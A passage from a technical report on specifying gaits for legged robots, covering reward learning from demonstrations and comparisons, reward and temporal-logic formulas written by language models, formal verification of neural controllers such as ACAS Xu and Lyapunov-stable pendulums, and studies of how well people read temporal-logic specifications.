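Inferring a reward function from recordings is difficult because many reward functions fit any set of recordings. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every controller equally good. Doubling a reward function that fits produces another, as does adding potential-based hints, which Ng and colleagues proved leave the best controllers unchanged.

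These variants are mostly harmless, but others lead to different behaviour in new conditions. Suppose we record someone walking on a level pavement at 1.4 m/s, the speed at which they use the least energy per metre. The recording fits both a reward for keeping to 1.4 m/s and a reward for using little energy per metre. On a steep hill, the first reward would make a robot keep up its speed, while the second would let it slow down. A recording of the same person on a hill would help distinguish them, but the two rewards might still produce different behaviour on ice.

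An algorithm therefore needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates. A common one is that the demonstrator is more likely to produce trajectories with higher total reward, which resembles the assumption behind the comparison model. Comparisons don't fully determine the scores either. Adding the same constant to the score at every moment changes both clips' totals equally, so the answers can't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores so that they average zero. This is safe when every attempt lasts equally long, but not if a robot can avoid negative scores by ending its attempt early.

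### A classifier in place of a definition

In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) work on physically simulated animated characters. They note that measuring how natural a movement looks has long been a basic problem in animation. Rules such as symmetry, stability and low effort help, but they don't suit every movement and need careful balancing. Peng and colleagues replace these rules with an adversarial motion prior, a classifier trained to tell recorded human movement from the character's.

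The classifier receives two successive moments, a thirtieth of a second apart, and returns a number D. Its training pushes D towards 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the character's. The character then earns a style reward of

max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0, and 0 when D = −1. As the character improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences, so the two train together. The total reward gives equal weight to style and to the task, which might be moving in a given direction at a given speed.

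We can work out what this reward encourages. If a movement makes up a share a of the recordings and a share b of the character's behaviour, the value of D that minimises the classifier's error is

D = (a − b) / (a + b)

A movement that only the character makes gets a D of −1 and earns nothing. A movement that the character makes less often than the recorded people do gets a positive D and earns more than 0.75. If the character copied the recordings perfectly, D would be 0 everywhere and every movement would earn 0.75. The score therefore depends on the character's current behaviour as well as on how natural a movement is, so it would be a poor test of a finished gait.

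The choice of recordings determines both the character's style and what it can do. The table shows results for a simulated humanoid that had to follow a commanded direction and speed. A perfect task score is 1. For the first three sets, the commanded speed was between 1 and 5 m/s.

| Recordings | Total length | People recorded | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 8 | 0.90 |
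| Walking only | 230 s | 5 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 3 | 0.63 |
| Walking like a zombie (commanded speed fixed at 1 m/s) | 18 s | 1 | 0.94 |

With the mixed recordings, the humanoid walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s, although nobody had specified when it should change gait. With only walking recordings, it never ran and couldn't reach the higher speeds. The zombie example shows that the classifier measures resemblance to the recordings, not whether a walk is upright or healthy, so if the people in the recordings stoop, the character gets its style reward for stooping.

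Designers still make several choices by hand. Peng and colleagues give the classifier the velocity and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the speeds, a character that was supposed to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground. These inputs don't include the force of a footfall, so the classifier could detect stomping only through its effect on the movement. Peng and colleagues also end most attempts when anything but a foot touches the ground. Christiano and colleagues had removed such rules from their tasks because they reveal part of the goal.

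A character trained this way on a large and varied set of recordings tends to imitate only a few of the movements. When Peng and colleagues trained one on a single recording of a front flip, it learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead of doing the flip.

Reference movements still stand in for a definition in recent work, such as the 2026 humanoid study mentioned in the first section.

### Errors outside the data

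A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data. Suppose people have compared only clips in which the torso tilts less than 0.3 radians. The network still returns a score for a tilt of 1 radian, but with no comparisons to correct it, that score could be much too high.

Training makes such errors more important, because it searches for behaviour with a high predicted score. If 1,000 ways of moving are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the movement with the highest predicted score will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. A search over many more movements, including strange ones, will usually find larger errors.

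When Christiano and colleagues collected all their human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and maximising it could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. If comparisons are spread throughout training, people see new behaviour as it appears and can rate it lower. A controller that keeps training after the comparisons end can still drift into behaviour that nobody has judged.

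A motion prior usually errs in the other direction, giving low scores to good movements that are missing from the recordings. Peng and colleagues' humanoid could get up after a fall once they added recordings of people getting up. The prior doesn't rule out every new movement, though. The humanoid also learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forwards, which none of the recordings showed.

A written formula can also be wrong, but it means the same thing in every situation. A limit of 0.3 radians doesn't change on an untested slope, and an engineer can read it and object to it.

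### Reward functions written by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a sentence into a reward function in ordinary code. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give OpenAI's GPT-4 an instruction and a compact description of the simulated robot and its surroundings. They run the code it returns and send back any error messages until the code works. They argue that these rewards are easier to interpret than neural networks learned from comparisons or demonstrations, and that such networks don't generalise beyond their training data.

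Their tasks included Hopper's backflip, which had taken 900 comparisons six years earlier. A reward function written from an instruction, without any human feedback, now produced a flip in all 100 attempts. The researchers judged success by watching videos and agreeing on a verdict, so the count depended on what they had in mind. Another instruction, for the Ant robot to lie down, didn't specify which way up it should be, and a user who saw the result had to add that its torso should be the other way round.

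*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a search over reward functions. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and writes 16 reward functions, each of which is used to train a controller. A fitness function written by people scores the controllers. GPT-4 then receives the best controller's reward function, with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds and each task has five searches, so a task takes up to 400 training runs. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

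The fitness function is a specification, so Eureka finds a better training signal for a goal that someone has already expressed in numbers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give "running in a stable gait" as an example of a goal that is hard to specify mathematically. For that goal, they replaced the fitness function with a person who watched a simulated humanoid and commented in plain words.

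| Version | What GPT-4 wrote | What the person reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for forward speed, with penalties for energy use, extreme joint angles and falling | A forward squat jump |
| 2 | Added terms for alternating legs, feet on the ground and an upright torso | A "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso |
| 3 | Doubled the weight on an upright torso and added terms for height | Hopping on one foot |
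| 4 | Added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso had disappeared |
| 5 | Restored that penalty | – |

The final gait was slightly slower than the one from the original search, but most of 20 people who had not worked on the project preferred it. The process resembles the way van Marum and colleagues added terms to Digit's reward, except that the person didn't have to write any code.

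Somebody should still read it. The term for "alternating" legs is the absolute difference between two joint readings at a single moment. If the readings come from the two legs, a robot that holds one leg forward and hops on the other can collect this reward continuously. The term meant to penalise jumping has a programming error, at least as printed. It counts the feet off the ground across all the robots training together and subtracts that total from each robot's score, so a robot that jumps loses no more than the others do.

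A requested gait is easier to check if the language model writes something shorter than a reward function. In Google Research's *SayTap*, the model writes a row of zeros and ones for each foot of a four-legged robot, much like the footfall tables earlier in this report. A controller trained to follow such patterns then carries out the one it is given. Users can ask for a slow trot, or they can say only that everyone is going on a picnic and leave the language model to choose a suitable gait.

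### Temporal-logic formulas written by language models

In September 2026, Atasever and colleagues asked language models for STL formulas instead of reward code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 each received the same task description for the simulated robot Barkour and a grammar of permitted formulas. Both models wrote formula templates without numbers.

As with the hand-written formulas, the numbers came from recordings of specialised controllers, which served as experts. Atasever and colleagues then calculated the robustness of each completed formula on these recordings. They discarded any formula with a negative median, which meant that the experts violated it more than half the time. The remaining formulas became a training score much like the one for the earlier hand-written formulas.

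The table shows each robot's success rate on speed, using the same criterion as before, and whether it used the intended gait, again judged by eye. Atasever and colleagues did not rate the gait when a robot failed on speed.

| Commanded speed | Intended gait | Hand-written STL | GPT-5.5 STL | Qwen 3.6 STL | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m/s | Walking trot | 100%, right gait | 100%, right gait | 100%, wrong gait | 100%, right gait |
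| 1.0 and 1.3 m/s | Trot | 100%, right gait | 100%, right gait | 100%, wrong gait | 100%, wrong gait |
| 1.6 m/s | Trot | 100%, right gait | 100%, partly right | 100%, right gait | 100%, wrong gait |
| 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s | Bound | 100%, right gait | 0% | 100%, right gait | 0% |

Only the hand-written formulas produced both the right speed and the right gait at every commanded speed. The formulas from GPT-5.5 worked well up to 1.3 m/s, but at 1.9 m/s and above the robot stayed on its feet but missed the commanded speed. With Qwen's formulas, the robot reached every commanded speed but used the wrong gait at the five lowest.

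For the robot trained on the hand-written formulas, the July paper by Atasever and colleagues reported 70 per cent success at 2.1 m/s, whereas the September paper reports 100 per cent, each from 20 attempts. A controller that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would succeed in all 20 attempts less than once in a thousand tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The energy figures also differ slightly at two speeds, which suggests that the two papers used different training runs or settings. If so, the result at 2.1 m/s varies from run to run, and other entries in the table may too.

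Temporal logic may have contributed less to the Qwen results than the table suggests. Atasever and colleagues tried five window lengths for each set of formulas and kept the one that performed best in validation. For Qwen's gait formulas, only the one-step window gave 100 per cent success on speed at every command. With 30 steps, the rate fell to 28 per cent. But a one-step window had not reliably produced the intended gaits with the hand-written formulas, so choosing a window mainly for its success on speed could have removed most of the gait requirement. The robot's bounding at high speed isn't enough to show that the gait formulas had an effect, because robots with no gait requirement also learned to bound.

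### The right speed with an unnatural gait

Atasever and colleagues trained those robots in a second experiment, where the specification did not prescribe a gait. This time the ranking of the two language models was reversed. With Qwen's formulas, the robot failed every attempt at 1.6 m/s and above. With GPT-5.5's formulas, it met the speed criterion in every attempt at all nine speeds, as did a robot trained with Text2Reward. A different answer from either model might have changed the ranking again, so the experiment compares particular sets of formulas more than the models themselves.

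The two successful robots are the ones described earlier that moved with a bouncing, bound-like gait even at 0.3 m/s. Atasever and colleagues call this visibly unnatural. The next table compares these robots at that speed with two that walked properly.

| Robot at 0.3 m/s | Gait | Success on speed | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written STL | Walking trot | 100% | 2.10 |
| Walking specialist | Walking trot | 100% | 0.92 |
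| GPT-5.5 STL, no gait prescribed | Bound-like | 100% | 1.16 |
| Text2Reward, no gait prescribed | Bound-like | 100% | 0.91 |

All four also survived every attempt. A person watching the videos can identify the two unnatural gaits at once, but nobody could pick them out from these numbers. Someone who went by energy use would reject the hand-written STL robot first.

### What the expert filter can and cannot catch

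The filter helps remove requirements that sound reasonable but don't fit the gait. Suppose a language model generates the requirement that a bounding robot always keep at least two feet on the ground. An expert that bounds leaves the ground in every stride, so every window as long as a stride contains a violation. The median robustness is therefore negative, and the filter rejects the formula.

The filter's strictness depends on the window length. If an expert breaks a condition at a random 5 per cent of moments, 79 per cent of 30-moment windows contain at least one violation. The filter would discard an "always" formula for that condition over the 30-moment window but keep the same formula with a one-step window.

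For many templates, the filter rejects few formulas, because the experts nearly always satisfy limits fitted to their own movement, even if they all lean too far forward. In that case, the filter would reject a formula with a correct, stricter fixed limit on the lean, because the experts exceed it.

The filter also can't detect a requirement that is too loose. "The body is always above the floor" passes by a wide margin and excludes almost nothing. The filter can't add a requirement that nobody wrote, either. At 0.3 m/s, a limit on the number of steps per second or on vertical movement might have prevented the bouncing gait. The walking specialist's recordings contain the data for setting either limit, but the filter uses recordings only to reject formulas that a language model has proposed.

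All the examples in the filter show behaviour that somebody has already accepted, so they can reveal that a specification is too strict but not that it is too loose. Somebody has to look at behaviour that satisfies a loose specification to find out what it allows. The viewers in Christiano and colleagues' work do this throughout training, because they compare clips of a robot that is being trained to score well on the current reward model. The person who reported the duck walk did the same for a reward function written in code.

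## Proving that a learned controller meets its specification

A robot can start from infinitely many states, and trials can test only a finite number of them. A proof can cover every state in a specified set, as long as the mathematical model of the robot is accurate.

Some proofs establish an open-loop property, meaning that certain inputs to the network alone always lead to certain outputs. A closed-loop property concerns the controller and the robot running together, for example that a robot starting from certain states never falls. Closed-loop properties are harder to prove because they involve the robot's physics and thousands of decisions in a row.

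### One decision and a whole flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises drones when to turn. Its rules originally filled a large table. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network receives five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It chooses one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

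*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as the oldest benchmark in the field. The system's engineers wrote nine properties for them. Property 3 forbids the networks from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of Property 3 covers infinitely many inputs but only one decision, so it doesn't show where the drone goes after it turns or what the networks will advise a second later.

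Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether a drone and an intruder aircraft stay apart. They generously assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. They counted it as a collision when the two came within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other at the same altitude.

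One method rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one. Starting from every collision state, the computer works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisories that led there. If every backward path reaches a point where no possible earlier state remains, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches a state in which the intruder was still out of range, about 18.5 km away, the computer replays the flight without rounding.

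The first search found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay without rounding also ended in a collision. In one case the drone was already moving out of the path of a pursuing intruder when the networks turned it back. Property 3 restricts a single advisory, but this collision resulted from a series of advisories. Similarly, someone might prove that a robot's network always presses the toes down when the body leans forward. The robot could still fall, because its capture point might already be too far ahead for the toes to stop the fall.

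Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 305 to 366 m/s, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 294 m/s they found another collision. The proof applies to the networks only if the drone also rounds their inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 366 m/s each could cross the 300-metre danger zone in 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

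### Why a pendulum returns to upright

A simple closed-loop example is a pendulum that stands on its end, with a motor at the pivot. It resembles a stiff robot that balances using only its ankles. Its state consists of its angle from upright and how fast that angle is changing. At each time step, a network takes both as input and sets the motor's torque.

To prove that the pendulum returns to upright, we need a quantity that shrinks at every step. The tilt itself won't work, because a pendulum that is moving away from upright will tilt further before the motor can turn it around. Engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function V, which depends on both angle and speed and behaves somewhat like energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions it must meet. Choose a box B of states around upright and a number ρ,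 and let S be the part of the box where V is below ρ. (This S is unrelated to the set of trajectories in the first section.) The conditions are:

- V is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, and positive in every other state.
- From every state in S, V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(now), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- From every state in S, the next state is inside B.

If the pendulum starts in S, V is smaller after one step and the state is still in the box, so the new state is also in S. The same reasoning applies to every later step. With κ = 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps. V keeps shrinking towards zero, so the pendulum approaches upright.

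The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the pendulum returns to upright and settles there. S is the part of that region that the proof covers. V may be a neural network trained together with the controller. The proof holds however V was found, as long as V meets the conditions.

Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in the box, including in states from which the pendulum might never recover. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require V to shrink only within S. In their example, every state in a square moves towards the centre. The older approach could certify only the largest disc that fits inside the square, which covers 79 per cent of its area, while theirs certifies the whole square.

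### Bounds and counterexamples

Nobody can check the conditions one state at a time, so a verification program calculates bounds that hold over a whole range of states. Most of the steps in a typical network are weighted sums and an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network that computes

ReLU(θ) + ReLU(−θ)

Suppose the output is max(0, θ) + max(0, −θ), which equals the size of the tilt θ, regardless of direction. If θ lies between −1 and 1, we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2. That bound is too loose because the two terms cannot both be large for the same θ.

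Straight-line bounds take this into account. Over the same range, ReLU(θ) is at most (θ + 1) / 2, and ReLU(−θ) is at most (1 − θ) / 2. When we add these bounds, θ cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the program in Li and colleagues' tutorial, does this for the entire condition. It treats the network, the pendulum's physics and V as one calculation, bounds each nonlinear step above and below with straight lines, and combines these lines into a bound that depends only on the starting state.

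These bounds can still be too loose. At θ = 0, the straight lines allow an output of 1, although the true output is 0. If a proof fails for this reason, the program splits the range and tries again. The tiny network is a straight line on either side of zero, so splitting there makes the bounds exact. On a graphics card, the program can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. If it runs out of time, the condition remains neither proved nor refuted.

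Before attempting a proof, the program searches for a counterexample, which is a state in S from which V doesn't shrink enough or the next state leaves the box. It starts from many guesses and moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse. The pendulum might still recover from such a state, so the fault could lie in V, in the controller or in both.

Training can use counterexamples to adjust both the controller and the Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) used a verifier that either certified the Lyapunov condition or produced counterexamples. Running a full verifier repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and Yang and colleagues found that a quick search for counterexamples was enough during training. They still had to run the verifier at the end, because a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

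### Sizes and run times

The table shows verification times for controllers from Yang and colleagues and for controllers trained with a newer method, certified training. The quadrotors are small simulated aircraft that move only in a vertical plane.

| System | Numbers in the state | Yang and colleagues | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum with only an angle sensor | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s |
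| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with a laser range sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |

The pendulum with only an angle sensor needs a second network to estimate its state. The proof therefore covers four numbers: the true angle and speed, and the error in the estimate of each.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) describes the newer method, which uses the verifier's bounds during training to make the controller easier to verify. The times in the last column are also shorter because the verifier starts with the pieces into which training has already split the box. Without this initial split, the verifier had not finished verifying the last system after 12 hours. It examined 2.7 billion pieces for that system.

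The certified region tends to fill less of the box as the number of dimensions grows. With certified training, S fills 88 per cent of the box for the simple pendulum but only about 0.1 per cent for the quadrotor with the laser sensor. A region with a small share of the volume can still extend fairly far in each dimension. One that reaches half as far as the box in all eight dimensions has only 1/256 of its volume, but most of the states in the quadrotor's box still have no guarantee.

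The same work on certified training states that it covers only low-dimensional systems. Small systems were still common in 2026. In August, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reported a proof for an iron ball held in the air by a magnet, a system whose state consists of three numbers.

### What the pendulum theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the pendulum returns to upright from every state in S. For any chosen distance, the pendulum eventually comes within that distance of upright and stays there, a property that temporal logic expresses as "eventually always". The theorem doesn't apply outside S, where the pendulum may or may not recover.

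Which states belong to S depends heavily on the motor's torque limit. Earlier proofs allowed up to 8.15 times the greatest torque that gravity can exert on the pendulum. For the pendulum with only an angle sensor, Yang and colleagues limited the motor to a third of gravity's greatest torque. That motor cannot hold the pendulum still at a tilt of more than about 19 degrees. Beyond that angle, the pendulum can return directly to upright only if it is already moving back fast enough.

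The theorem also doesn't cover walking, because it concerns a system that settles into one state, and a walking robot never settles. A robot that stood still forever would satisfy it. The theorem limits how far the pendulum leans on the way back only by keeping it inside the box, so limiting a robot's tilt during recovery would need a separate condition.

A related tool, the barrier function, is useful when a system must stay safe but need not settle. The function is positive or zero in safe states and negative in all others, and the proof shows that it never becomes negative if the system starts in a safe state. Such a proof could cover a walking robot, but someone would have to find a set of states that the robot never leaves as it walks.

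### Staying close to a trusted controller

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) develops a way to replace a controller that engineers already trust with a neural network, and to prove that the replacement's outputs differ from the original's by no more than a fixed amount ε. The example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances upright, whose original controller used a standard hand-written formula. The method combines Marabou, which verifies neural networks, with Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs in general. It applies to controllers that repeat the same calculation in every cycle and keep no memory between cycles.

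Attala's guarantee concerns what the software sends out, so the Segway's tilt requires a further argument. The trusted controller must be able to keep the Segway up even when its commands are wrong by ε. One could establish this with a version of the Lyapunov condition that Li and colleagues give for disturbances:

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(now) + d

Here d is the most that a disturbance can add to V in one step. If d is no larger than κ · ρ, the state stays within the region where V is at most ρ, provided it also stays inside the box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, for example, command errors can add as much as 0.1 to V at each step without pushing the vehicle out of the certified region, though it may keep wobbling instead of settling.

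A network that passes this test has any faults of the controller it imitates. The test would also reject a network that balanced better by acting differently. The test suits cases where the network is useful because it is faster or smaller than the original controller, as with the ACAS Xu networks that replaced a lookup table.

### Starting from a safety envelope

A safety envelope is a set of rules that may permit several actions in a given state, together with a proof that any permitted action is safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use such envelopes to derive specifications for networks, with a method called VerSAILLE.

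Their running example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits coasting or accelerating only when the gap is large enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car is closing the gap at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. If it brakes at once, it needs just over 10 m to avoid a collision. If it coasts for half a second first, it needs just over 15 m, and if it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half second, it needs about 17.4 m. At a gap of 16 m, it can therefore safely brake or coast, but not accelerate at 2 m/s².

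VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone. For every gap and closing speed covered by the envelope's proof, the network must choose an acceleration that the envelope permits. Teuber and colleagues prove that a car controlled by a network that meets this condition will never hit the car in front, however long the trip lasts. Many closed-loop methods prove safety only for a limited time, often measured in seconds.

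An open-loop property can therefore guarantee closed-loop safety if it is derived from a proof about the physics. Property 3 for ACAS Xu is a sensible rule for one situation, but no such proof shows that following it prevents collisions. Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. In some scenarios they proved safety with no time limit, and in others they identified the regions where the networks were unsafe.

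A walking robot's envelope could specify where the robot may place its next foot in each state. The pendulum model is a starting point because it predicts which footholds let the robot stop. But someone would still have to prove that these footholds are safe for the robot's whole body.

### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs depends on a model. In VerSAILLE's example, the car in front never brakes. Yang and colleagues assume their equations of motion are exact and only the starting state is uncertain. A proof based on the simpler motor model that PhoneBot's designers rejected could have guaranteed recoveries the real robot was too weak to make. A disturbance term can allow for some error, but only if the designer's limit on the disturbance is correct.

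Proofs also depend on assumptions about sensors and terrain. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor with the laser sensor flies at a constant height of 1 m above the ground. The sensor measures distance along six rays, and the formula for its readings assumes flat ground. A box on the floor would change the readings in a way the theorem doesn't cover. This problem is worse for a legged robot, because the ground also determines the forces on its feet.

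Someone also has to translate the requirement into the network's input numbers. The "embedding gap" is Cordeiro and colleagues' term for the difference between these numbers and the concepts people use. For example, a designer may represent "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Checking the whole range from 0 to 1 takes less computation, but values in between, such as 0.97, have no meaning, so the verifier may report a counterexample that could never happen.

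Two situations that are almost the same in reality can have very different numerical inputs. ACAS Xu represents directions as angles between −π and π, so two nearly identical directions can fall at opposite ends of the range. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the intruder's direction crossed this boundary. They consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

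The gap is wider for PhoneBot, whose network has no input for body height or foot contact. The network's inputs alone are not enough to check a requirement such as "at least one foot is on the ground". A proof would also need a model that relates the sensor readings to the body's position and the floor's shape.

The proof and the robot can use different arithmetic. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found violations in networks that had passed verification with real numbers, once rounding was included. Verifying the program that runs on the robot would avoid this problem, but existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural-network code.

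*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers compared simulation with hardware for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. They wrote 20 requirements for the arm and checked them with proofs and with monitors that ran alongside the robot. The physical tests revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

### Searching for failures in simulation

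Falsification is the search for a trajectory that violates the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) points out that falsification is good at finding faults but gives no guarantee when it finds none. It can use the same detailed simulator used to train the controller, so it works on robots far too complex for current proof methods. A failure is also easy to understand, because an engineer can replay it.

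Bak and Tran compared their backward method with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with random starting states. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the difference in altitude was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions. In the few collisions that simulation found in this second case, the drone never flew faster than 105 m/s, while the backward method had found a collision with the drone flying at 294 m/s.

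If a robot completes 10,000 independent trials without a fall, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it falls in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 trials of that kind. The figure depends on how the tester chose the trials, and we learn little from it about combinations of slope, shove and foot position that the tests seldom include. Corso and colleagues review searches that steer the simulator towards failures instead of sampling at random.

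Tests of this kind are the usual evidence for humanoids. In November 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reported experiments on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, using a training method designed to keep the probability of a safety violation low. The method produced substantially fewer ten-second episodes with at least one violation, as a share of all episodes, than standard training with similar rewards. In a squatting task, however, standard training did about as well once its reward included a suitably weighted safety penalty. Because the experiments only measured violation rates, they don't prove that either controller will avoid violations.

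### How far proofs have reached for walking robots

A proof about walking has to handle a repeating cycle and the sudden change in speed when a foot lands. One approach compares the robot's state at the same point in successive strides. If every state in a safe set leads back to the set one stride later, without a fall in between, a robot that starts there can walk forever in the model. The proof then shows both that every state in the set is viable and that this particular controller keeps the robot up.

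In April 2026, *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* reported a controller and a certified set of this general kind for a planar walker, a model that moves only in a vertical plane and so can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) pursues a weaker guarantee, which holds with a stated probability. The planar walker is the most complete walking body with a certified set among these studies, and none of them proves anything about the full body of a humanoid. A proof for a larger legged robot may exist elsewhere.

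Much of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. A robot with thirteen joints has 38 dimensions, compared with eight for the largest quadrotor problem above. Halving the range of each dimension once would create 2³⁸ pieces, or about 275 billion. A verifier doesn't have to split every range everywhere, but many conditions would need much finer splits in some places.

For humanoids, proofs have so far covered only simplified models. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) provides a safety certificate for a pendulum model of the Digit humanoid. The certificate uses a barrier function to limit how the model's state may change from one step to the next. During training, the certificate contributes to the reward. While the robot walks, it is used to move each planned foothold by the smallest amount that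 keeps the pendulum model within its limits.

Paredes and Hereid tested the full robot only in simulation. In a trial with an external disturbance, the controller with the certificate violated the safety limits less often than one without it, but the robot's sideways speed showed larger temporary swings. The theorem covers only the pendulum model, so it doesn't rule out a violation by the full robot.

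## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

A proof can show that a controller meets a formula, but not that the formula describes the walk people had in mind, because nobody has written that intention down in mathematics. An engineer can write a second formula and have a computer look for trajectories on which the two disagree, but a person still has to decide which formula is right about each one. Validation therefore depends on a person judging either the formula or the behaviour it allows.

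*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system, LIMP, that translates ordinary-language instructions into temporal logic formulas and uses them to plan. Its guarantee covers the translated formula and assumes that the system has linked the words to the right objects and modelled the robot's actions correctly. A person has to inspect the formula to check that it expresses what the user wanted, which works only if that person can tell what the formula allows.

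### Can people read a formal requirement?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. A robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting an opponent. Each person saw 30 pairs of a map and an STL specification, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

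On average, people got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected 50 per cent. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no measurable difference, although people preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

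Most people recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Someone who made the same mistake with a gait formula would picture a good walk, see that it satisfies the formula and approve it without checking whether bad walks satisfy it too.

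A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to correct this by making people work through examples. Its 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". One of these groups also had software that rejected any path that broke the specification. Accuracy was 67 per cent with this feedback, 66 per cent with drawing alone and 62 per cent in a control group that drew nothing, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so these scores are not necessarily an improvement on the earlier 45 per cent.

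The drawings help explain the errors. When a specification was invalid, people who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the rules well enough to find three winning paths, but this could not show that no losing path existed. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Both experiments used an unfamiliar game, a single session and mostly untrained people, so an engineer who works with gait formulas every day might do better. But training doesn't remove the problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic (LTL). The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience missed it.

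| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The recovery requirement from the section on temporal logic is that if the tilt reaches 0.30 radians, it must soon drop below that limit and stay there. Without "always" in front, the formula applies only to the first moment of the trajectory, so a robot that starts upright satisfies it even if it falls over a second later.

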